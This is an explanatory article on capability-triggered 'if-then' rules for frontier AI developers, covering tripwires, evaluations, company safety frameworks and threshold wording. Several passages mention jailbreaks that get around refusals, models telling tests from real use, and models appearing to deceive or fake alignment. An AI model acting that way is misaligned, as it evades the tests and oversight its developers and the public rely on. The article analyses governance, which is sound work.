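# Capability-triggered rules for advanced AI

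## What a capability-triggered rule is

A capability-triggered rule is a rule for AI developers whose obligations begin only when someone finds that a model has a specified capability, or is close to having it. Until then the developer has to do little except test, but once the rule is triggered it must put safeguards in place, such as stronger security, restricted access or a halt to the work. Such rules appear in company policies, statutes and treaty proposals, and many writers call them if-then commitments. For example, a rule might state that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, then its developer must make sure the public cannot get that help from it.

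The rules concern general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce computer code and answer scientific questions. Developers create these abilities by training a model on very large amounts of data, rather than programming them one by one. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Training can also produce abilities that nobody planned. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, note that developers often discover these abilities only after releasing a model. Rule-makers therefore cannot identify a model's dangers from its design and have to rely on tests.

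A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars for computing power, data and specialised labour. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers can count FLOP much more easily than they can measure danger, so some rules use training compute as a stand-in trigger in place of capability.

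An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Its result depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance through better prompts, extra training or added tools. A model that fails a test may pass it after more thorough elicitation.

### Between precaution and wait-and-see

Under a precautionary approach, a government or company imposes safeguards before anyone has shown that the danger is real. Aircraft and medical device makers work partly in this way, because they have to argue with evidence that a product is safe. Under a wait-and-see approach, a government or company imposes rules only after harm has occurred or the evidence of danger is clear. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so policymakers who act early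 may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

A capability-triggered rule sets out now what a developer must do if later tests show that its model has a given ability. The safeguards apply once the model has shown that ability, even if nobody has built a weapon with its help. The rule therefore takes effect earlier than a wait-and-see approach would, and its supporters hope this will make it acceptable to people with opposite forecasts about AI.

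How precautionary a capability-triggered rule is depends on its wording. If the obligations begin only once a tester has demonstrated a capability, developers may proceed with any model not yet shown to have it, and the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects danger. Bengio and colleagues recommend automatic triggers, but in the same paper they reject treating powerful systems as "safe unless proven unsafe" and want developers to carry the burden of proof. A rule can meet that demand if it takes effect when testers cannot rule a capability out, which makes it much more precautionary.

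Capability-triggered rules suit discrete catastrophes that safeguards could prevent. For harms that build up through many small incidents, monitoring and responding as they occur may work better than a commitment made in advance.

### A worked example: advice on making weapons

The most detailed example of a triggered rule and the limits on what such rules can handle both come from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of triggered rules in 2023. He is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that such rules would bind, and discloses a financial interest through her in Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI.

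The danger in Karnofsky's example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still would also want to. He cites one estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genetic sequence is public. A model that could coach a beginner by looking at photographs of the work and diagnosing mistakes would greatly increase that number.

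Karnofsky's trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the capability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In notes to the paper, he describes the person as probably having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance is, for instance, one above 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the toll of Covid-19 (an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths) as a point of reference. A lower threshold for damage could include weapons that are easier to make, and a model would then reach the tripwire sooner.

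The ideal test would be an experiment in which determined beginners received basic equipment, the usual public sources and the model, while a control group received everything except the model. Researchers would count how many people in each group managed to make and release the weapon. Nobody can run this experiment, most obviously because it would mean releasing weapons. Researchers could substitute a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, but such studies are slow and expensive. They could also let beginners consult a human expert by chat, note where the expert's help made the difference, and turn those exchanges into quick automated questions.

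When Karnofsky wrote, most evaluations were even simpler and tested a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than coaching a weapon-maker, so a model that answers badly probably lacks the tripwire capability, but answering well doesn't show that a model has it. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer between the level at which a rule takes effect and the level that people think is dangerous. The developer has to act when evaluations suggest that the tripwire is near.

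Two safeguards then apply. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting weapons advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both are needed because, although developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals, and anyone with the weights can undo the refusal training. Both safeguards specify a result and let the developer choose the method. To check the first, Karnofsky suggests a red team, a group that attacks the protections and certifies them only if its attacks fail. For the second, he points to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on the security needed against different kinds of thief.

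A developer that cannot provide these safeguards must not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. The rule bans storage because thieves can take even an unreleased model from a company's servers. This is the severe part of the rule, since a developer that finishes training such a model without adequate security is already in breach. Karnofsky concludes that developers would likely have to pause further development once warning signs appeared. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives an earlier, milder example about bioweapons, in which a developer with inadequate security would protect the existing weights as well as it could and avoid developing further models with the capability.

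### The five parts of a rule

Karnofsky's example describes the capability and the safeguards precisely, but the rest in less detail. He discusses company boards and outside auditors without settling who decides that a model has reached the tripwire. A halt ends when the safeguards are ready, but the rule doesn't specify when the safeguards themselves may lapse. A usable rule needs five parts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew up a similar list for company policies in 2023, and the table compares the two.

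| Part | What the rule must settle | Nearest component in METR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that switches the obligations on | Limits |
| Test | How, and how often, testers look for that condition | Evaluation |
| Declaring body | Who has authority to say that a model has met it | Accountability, in part |
| Safeguards | What the developer must then do, including any halt | Protections; response |
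| End or revision | When the obligations lapse, and who may change them | Response and accountability, in part |

A capability threshold is a trigger stated as something a model can do. The test used to check for it can measure something different. In the weapons example, the trigger is a beginner's chance of success, but the test may be a set of biology questions. Somebody has to judge whether a given score on those questions means that the model has reached the threshold. If the developer makes that judgement, it has a great deal of money at stake in the answer. METR's accountability component therefore includes ways for outsiders to verify that a developer is keeping its commitments.

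The fifth part is easy to neglect because a model that has acquired a dangerous capability will usually keep it, but the risk from that capability can change with conditions outside the model. Karnofsky notes that tight control over materials and services such as DNA synthesis might make a weapon infeasible to produce even with expert advice, in which case the same capability would call for weaker safeguards. Bengio and colleagues want requirements to relax if AI progress slows.

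Revision can also work against the rule's purpose, because a developer can escape any trigger by rewriting the rule unless conditions limit when it may do so. For example, METR suggested that a company might write in an exception that applies if competitors press ahead with comparably dangerous models and the company has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

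### Origin and spread

The idea took shape in 2023 as voluntary company policies. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. Such a policy specifies the capabilities a developer can handle with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would stop building or deploying more capable models until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023, and METR set out the general idea a week later. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* singled out the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic loosened that commitment in 2026. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described them as a first step companies could take before regulation.

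Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors extended the idea to governments in a paper that first circulated in October 2023 and appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024. They called for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", and asked companies to publish "if-then" commitments to cover the time until regulation was ready.

A day after the *Science* publication, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. The UK government said that in the extreme case the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. The Seoul text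 is looser than the weapons example, because a risk threshold depends on guesses about users and defences as well as on what a model can do.

Karnofsky's paper followed in September 2024. He credits the term "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper, but he uses it for a general framework that companies or regulators could adopt, which he states as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had relatively detailed frameworks of this kind at the time. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. Four more companies had also joined the original Seoul signatories by then.

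Capability-triggered rules are now common among leading developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, and that many of the actions in these frameworks are based on if-then commitments. Several developers announced that year that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out a model having crossed a capability threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of this practice into law.

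However, the frameworks differ a good deal in what happens after a trigger. In the report's comparison of twelve developers, Meta stops development at its highest risk level, while the chip maker NVIDIA requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harm in context, which is hardly a capability threshold. The report also describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain, partly because outsiders have seldom assessed whether companies comply. The twelve published frameworks are therefore much better evidence that companies find such rules acceptable than that the rules protect anyone.

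### Measurement and timing

To protect people, such a rule needs a trigger that can be measured reliably. A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires although the dangerous capability is absent, which may happen when a model has memorised the answers to a test. A miss occurs when the capability is present but the trigger does not fire. METR warned in 2023 that researchers might not manage to build tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. The *Science* paper states that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may show it in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. By 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* had also noted that models were more commonly distinguishing tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

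Even an accurate test can come too late. Response time runs from the last test before a model crosses the threshold until the safeguards work. During part of that time, the model may have the dangerous capability before its developer has the protection in place. Some safeguards take a long time to build. Karnofsky described reliable refusal of harmful requests as an unsolved problem with no guarantee of when it would be solved, and METR thought that the most extreme capabilities might require advances in the basic science of AI safety. A wider buffer gives developers more time, but it also triggers the rule for more models that turn out to be harmless. How early a rule should activate therefore depends on how reliable its tests are.

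## Why optimists and pessimists might accept the same rule

People who work on AI disagree about when models will gain dangerous capabilities, and some doubt that they ever will. Karnofsky argues that a rule triggered by such capabilities could be "an appealing compromise" between these views. Someone who thinks a model could soon guide a novice through making a weapon can expect the rule to bring important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks this is decades away can expect it to require little beyond evaluations.

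The compromise also attracts some people who would prefer an immediate worldwide halt to work on more capable models but see no coalition for one. They try instead to establish that certain findings would justify a pause. Anyone who accepts that principle can add further conditions later. Developers find a triggered rule easier to accept than an immediate halt because they do not have to give up anything they are already doing.

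### The bargain in numbers

As an invented example, suppose that safeguards cost 10 units and testing costs 0.5. The safeguards prevent 50 units of harm if the dangerous capability arrives and none if it never does. An optimist gives the capability a 5 percent chance of arriving, and a pessimist gives it 80 percent. For simplicity, assume that the test is perfect and that the safeguards work as soon as the rule is triggered.

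Under the triggered rule, everyone loses 0.5 to testing and gains 40 (the 50 averted minus the 10 spent) if the capability arrives. The optimist expects a net gain of 0.05 × 40 − 0.5, or 1.5, and the pessimist expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.5, or 31.5.

An unconditional rule requires the safeguards immediately, so nobody needs to test. The optimist expects 0.05 × 50 − 10, a loss of 7.5, while the pessimist expects 0.8 × 50 − 10, a gain of 30. The optimist would oppose the unconditional rule and accept the triggered one. The pessimist would accept either but slightly prefer the triggered rule.

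More generally, let *p* be the chance that the capability arrives, *b* the harm averted, *c* the cost of safeguards and *t* the cost of testing. The triggered rule is worth *p*(*b* − *c*) − *t* and the unconditional rule is worth *pb* − *c*. With the numbers above, the triggered rule is worth having for anyone who puts the chance of arrival above 1.25 percent, while the unconditional rule requires a chance above 20 percent. The compromise wins over people between those two figures. Someone certain that the capability will never arrive loses only the 0.5 spent on testing. Above 95 percent, the unconditional rule is better, because testing costs more than the expected saving from avoiding the safeguards.

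The optimist may not gain, however, because some safeguards take so long to build that a developer must start paying for them before the trigger. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security team and several others "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. If a developer must spend 3 of the 10 units in advance, the optimist's expected gain of 1.5 becomes a loss of 1.35, while the pessimist still expects to gain 30.9. The optimist is better off without the rule once advance spending passes about 1.6 units. Karnofsky expects doubters to pay for little beyond evaluations, but that is therefore true only if developers can add most of the safeguards quickly.

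The example also adds everyone's costs and benefits together. A developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the averted harm would have fallen on other people, so a company could accept every number above and still find the rule a bad deal for its shareholders.

### Disagreement about harm

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about how likely the capability is to arrive, but agree that the safeguards would avert 50 units of harm. Suppose someone agrees with the pessimist that the capability has an 80 percent chance of arriving, but thinks the safeguards would avert only 1 unit. This person expects the rule to impose a burden of 8.5 units (0.5 for testing plus 80 percent of 10 for the safeguards) and bring a benefit of 0.8.

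| Person in the invented example | Chance of arrival | Harm averted if it arrives | Net value of triggered rule | Net value of unconditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about arrival | 5% | 50 | +1.5 | −7.5 |
| Pessimist | 80% | 50 | +31.5 | +30 |
| Sceptic about harm | 80% | 1 | −7.7 | −9.2 |

The sceptic about harm has no reason to accept either rule, and the triggered rule gets worse for them as the capability becomes more likely. At a 5 percent chance of arrival, their expected loss would be only 0.95. A triggered rule can therefore help people agree when they differ about when a capability will arrive, but it does little to help when they differ about whether the capability would lead to harm that the safeguards would prevent.

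Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold a view close to the sceptic's. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power through measures such as auditing, monitoring, and giving a system access only to what it needs for its task. They also argue that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies such as electricity.

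Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. This slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability without reorganising anything. They acknowledge the difference in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they argue that the danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a capability, and on how well society prepares.

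Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software vulnerabilities at a scale no human can match. Defenders adopted the same tools and often had better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools strengthened security. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the steps that remain after someone gets advice, such as obtaining materials and applying practical know-how. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

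They also doubt that restrictions on the leading developers would achieve much. They estimate that models whose weights anyone can download are only months behind the most capable closed ones. Someone could therefore believe a capability is very dangerous and still estimate that restrictions would avert little harm, because a similar model will soon be available without the safeguards.

The evidence from computer security gives less reason to relax about biological weapons, because nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen as quickly as a company can patch its software. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time. If the weapon were biological, many people could die during a similar period of adjustment. A delay of a few months could then be very useful if defenders used it to prepare.

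A model's protections do not reliably survive the publication of its weights, so a rule for dangerous capabilities may have to forbid publication altogether. Karnofsky hopes that asking which capabilities should trigger such a ban will be more productive than arguing over whether open models are good or bad. He also accepts that some risks might justify stronger protections on closed models but not the loss of an open model's benefits. Two people with the same forecast and the same estimate of harm could therefore still disagree about the rule if they value those benefits differently.

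### What the two camps agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the magazine Asterisk, both sides agree that within a few years AI systems will probably match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, whereas the *AI 2027* team treats some of them as important evidence that AI is close to automating AI research. If a rule used a benchmark score as its trigger, both sides could agree that a model had reached it and still disagree about whether it mattered.

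They do disagree about when "strong AGI" will arrive. They define it as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides still agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developed and deployed within the next decade. On this capability, they resemble the optimist and the pessimist in the example much more closely, and a rule triggered by strong AGI might suit them both.

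But such a trigger would probably be far too late by the standards of *AI 2027*, which predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research and that most methods of control will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will make today's arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. An earlier trigger, such as the ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, would give more warning but bring back the disagreement about harm.

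In the joint essay, the two sides do agree on some policies. Both want the law to make developers disclose their safety measures, and both want independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These measures overlap with the testing and reporting that a capability-triggered rule requires before it is triggered. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time. In the terms of the example, they might accept the 0.5 for testing without agreeing to the 10 for safeguards.

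### Objections from pessimists

The pessimist prefers the triggered rule only if the test is accurate. In the example, the pessimist expects 31.5 from the triggered rule and 30 from the unconditional one. If the test misses the capability 5 percent of the time, the value of the triggered rule falls to 0.8 × 0.95 × 40 − 0.5, or 29.9, and the pessimist would rather have the safeguards immediately. Because tests will probably never rule a capability out completely, Karnofsky thinks the framework is unlikely to be conservative enough for some people who consider the risks huge and imminent.

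A supporter of triggered rules can reply that the pessimist usually can't get the unconditional rule. If the realistic alternative is no rule, even a test that misses the capability half the time gives the pessimist an expected gain of 15.5. An immediate halt might also work badly in practice. If only some countries took part, researchers could move elsewhere, and if nothing had gone wrong by the time the halt ended, people might take the next warning less seriously. A later pause would let researchers study more capable models first and would come when the evidence of danger was clearer.

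That reply assumes that accepting the compromise does not prevent a stricter rule. Politicians who have adopted a triggered rule may feel they have dealt with the problem, and advocates who spend years designing tests have less time to argue for immediate limits. People who worry about AI disagree about whether this has happened. Critics say the campaign for triggered rules took up talent and money but produced few clear tests or binding commitments. Supporters answer that calls to slow AI down immediately have achieved even less, while the practice of testing models and adding safeguards has changed how companies behave. The comparison is hard to settle because nobody knows what an equally large campaign for immediate limits would have achieved.

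Another objection is that people have already seen the kind of evidence that was supposed to make them stop. Someone writing a rule in 2020 might have required a pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since shown behaviour of this kind, and development has continued. Some critics conclude that developers should act as if they had made such commitments years ago, and pause until safety researchers have agreed on suitable safeguards and developers have put them in place. These critics would pause even if it were debatable whether a model had met the condition, because they think a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough.

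One reasonable answer is that nobody agreed to the imagined rule, so it cannot represent a compromise between people with different forecasts. Another is that, in hindsight, it is easy to choose triggers that we know models have met. Someone writing in 2020 may have pictured deception by a far more capable system, and the same behaviour in a weaker model may be much less dangerous. Karnofsky expected some early commitments to look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning, which is a good reason to allow revisions.

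These answers are less reassuring because they work equally well against almost any trigger. Each time a model meets a condition, someone can say that the condition was badly chosen and that the real danger lies further ahead. They may be right each time, but a rule that people can always reinterpret would never require anything. The objection gives pessimists a good reason to insist on written triggers and on limits to who may change them once a model comes close to meeting them. It is a weaker argument for an immediate pause, which would need evidence that present models are dangerous.

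### When the trigger is no longer distant

In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that even the best models did not seem close to the capability in his example. After several developers announced warnings in 2025, optimists who accepted a rule because they expected it would never be triggered may have to decide whether they still accept it.

Suppose the optimist in the example raises their estimate of the chance of arrival from 5 to 80 percent. The expected cost of the triggered rule rises from 1 to 8.5, but its expected benefit rises from 2.5 to 40. If the optimist really believes that the safeguards would avert 50 units of harm, faster progress should strengthen their support for the rule.

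However, accepting a rule with a distant trigger is weak evidence of what someone believes. A sceptic about harm expects to lose only 0.95 by accepting it when the chance of arrival is 5 percent, and might accept that loss to gain goodwill or avoid stricter regulation. When the chance reaches 80 percent, the same person expects to lose 7.7 and has a strong incentive to dispute the test or ask for a revision. Safeguards may also prove more burdensome than expected, especially for a developer that has to stop while its competitors continue. In 2026, Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause.

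Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate why progress alone may not change a sceptic's mind. In May 2026, after another year of rapid advances, they still preferred strengthening society's defences to restricting what companies could release. This fits their earlier position, which never depended on AI progress stopping. They have identified other evidence that would count against their view. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They have also said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable.

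Before adopting a triggered rule, the parties could state how much harm they expect the safeguards to prevent and what evidence would change their estimates. This would expose disagreements about harm while the trigger was still distant and the parties had less at stake. They could also put the rule into law, so that a developer could not withdraw on its own if it changed its mind as the trigger approached.

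## Choosing the capability that sets off the rule

Whoever writes a trigger has to start with a particular disaster and work back to something a model could do that would make it much more likely, because nobody can test a model for danger in general.

### From a feared event to a threshold

Suppose the feared event is a cyberattack that shuts down power and water plants across a country. The attackers would have to find flaws in the plants' software and write exploits, code that takes advantage of those flaws. They would then have to reach the computers that run the machinery and stay hidden until they could strike many plants at once. Many groups have a motive and some money, but most lack the skill. Zero-days, flaws the software maker does not yet know about, are especially hard to find.

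The threshold should describe a model that supplies the skill an attacker lacks. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes setting it at a model that could raise a moderately resourced state programme to the level of the top intelligence services. He counts only work done remotely, so the model need not bribe insiders or get into buildings. He also proposes a narrower threshold, for a model that dramatically speeds up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities. Such a model is less clearly dangerous because defenders could use it too, but new exploits might appear faster than they can respond.

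Words such as "moderately resourced" can still be read in many ways. A more specific rule, with invented numbers, might cover any model that gives 20 trained people with $10 million and a year at least a 10 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. Each number affects when the rule is triggered. If the drafter replaces the team with one untrained person, the model has to contribute much more, so the rule is triggered later. If the drafter lowers the damage to $100 million, much more ordinary crime counts, so the rule is triggered earlier. If the drafter leaves a number out, someone has to choose it later, and that person may already know which choice would trigger the rule.

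### What makes a good trigger

Karnofsky sets five criteria for a trigger:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to harm.
- The safeguards that would reduce the risk to a low level may be difficult to provide.
- Without them, there is a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of limit evaluations, his term for the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice.
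- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

For scale, he cites an estimate of $10 billion for the damage from NotPetya, a malicious program that spread in 2017, and estimates in the trillions of dollars for Covid-19. He does not put percentages on "non-trivial" and "substantial". If they meant 1 percent and 10 percent, both damage figures would imply an expected loss of $1 billion. The underlying principle is that the expected damage safeguards avert should exceed their cost plus the value of the benefits people lose when a developer delays or restricts a useful model.

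Harms that are easy to prevent are poor candidates for a triggered rule, because a developer can prevent them now. Such a rule is worth the effort of running mainly when the safeguards are too burdensome to adopt before they are needed. Fraud is also a poor candidate, because harms that accumulate slowly give people time to respond. A model might be very useful to fraudsters, but Karnofsky expects early incidents to make banks invest in better detection, perhaps with the same kind of AI, before the losses become too large.

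OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, lists similar criteria. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack like NotPetya could therefore matter under Karnofsky's criteria but fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severity.

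Karnofsky uses his criteria to pick six candidate capabilities. Besides the two cyber capabilities, he includes advising a non-expert on making a chemical or biological weapon and helping state programmes develop far more damaging ones. The other two are making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective and automating or greatly accelerating AI research. He thinks the case for very high damages is probably weaker for cyber than for some of the others, and he calls the whole list a sketch that further analysis could overturn.

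The two lists differ most clearly on persuasion. Karnofsky includes it partly because researchers can test it by measuring the cost of changing one person's vote, although he can't put a dollar value on the damage from a manipulated election. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, since nobody can fully study them without classified information. A drafter who requires both the capability and its damage to be measurable may therefore leave out some serious dangers.

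### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A more direct approach is to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold refers only to what a model can do. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

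Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and then identify the capability level at which the risk would be too high.

The cyber example shows how this could work, again with invented numbers. Suppose society will accept at most one additional $10 billion attack per decade because of AI, or 0.1 per year. Four groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a 1 percent chance of success without the model. The model may then raise each group's chance by at most 2.5 percentage points, since 4 × 0.025 = 0.1. The rule should therefore take effect when a model gives such a group more than a 3.5 percent chance of success. The 10 percent threshold in the earlier version is far too permissive, because it would allow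 about 0.36 additional attacks per year.

If 20 groups made the attempt each year, the permitted increase would be only 0.5 percentage points. Nobody knows the number of groups precisely, and a model that made attacks easier might also encourage more groups to try. The calculation therefore can't give an exact threshold, but it shows which assumptions matter.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because they address what society cares about and let people compare different dangers in the same units. When they wrote, companies setting capability thresholds seemed to focus more on whether a capability could cause a catastrophe than on how likely it was to do so. That can make a threshold too strict if, for example, few attackers could get access to the model.

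Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low one. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the highest acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on industry and country. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several. This seems right for now, since a tester can at least observe what a model does.

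Companies use both kinds of wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber offence as a risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes what the model itself would have to do.

### How companies word their thresholds

OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat.

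| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
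| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as indicated by a superhuman research agent or a fivefold acceleration lasting several months |

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. On 1 September, the company was still using the same Critical wording for cybersecurity.

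Other companies have made different choices about the same danger. Karnofsky quotes the biological thresholds that Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using in 2024. These are examples of how to word a threshold, not a guide to either company's current policy.

| Threshold | Who receives help | How much help | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
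| Google DeepMind (2024) | A non-expert | Significant help in developing known biological threats | "Other means", with no date |
| Anthropic (2024) | No particular person, though the company expected non-state attackers to benefit first | A substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe | Current resources such as search engines and textbooks |

None of the three wordings includes a success rate, so "meaningful", "significant" and "substantial" could each refer to a rise from 1 to 2 percent or from 1 to 20 percent. Anthropic's wording was also closer to a risk threshold, because a tester would have to consider how many people might attempt an attack as well as what the model could do.

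OpenAI's decision about its model Astra shows how competent readers can disagree. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

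One reader could accept this evidence as sufficient, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software and critical systems depend on them. Another could object that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, and that OpenAI did not explain how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI's summary referred to "many well-protected systems", which is easier to satisfy than "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second reader might still support the decision as a precaution.

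A drafter could reduce this kind of disagreement by requiring success against, say, five systems from a list of ten. But developers could train a model to do well or badly on those ten systems, and the list would soon be out of date. Some judgement is probably unavoidable, and a drafter can limit it by giving examples of evidence that would and would not be enough to set off the rule.

### Baselines, combinations and proof

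Some thresholds describe an absolute capability, such as finding zero-day vulnerabilities without human intervention. Others describe an increase over what people could already do. The increase better reflects the danger a model adds, since a model that only repeats textbook material adds little. But the size of the increase depends heavily on the starting point.

Suppose successive models raise an attacker's chance of success from 1 percent to 4, 7, 10 and 13 percent, and an increase of more than 5 percentage points triggers a rule. If testers compare each model with the one before, the increase is always 3 points and the rule is never triggered. If they compare every model with the original 1 percent, the second model triggers it. OpenAI avoids a moving baseline by using the tools of 2021 as a fixed one, although testers will find it increasingly difficult to recreate what a person could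 do with only those tools.

The argument for a moving baseline is that restricting one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI keeps the baseline fixed but may, under several conditions, adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. This approach seems better because competitors' decisions then don't affect whether a model has reached the threshold.

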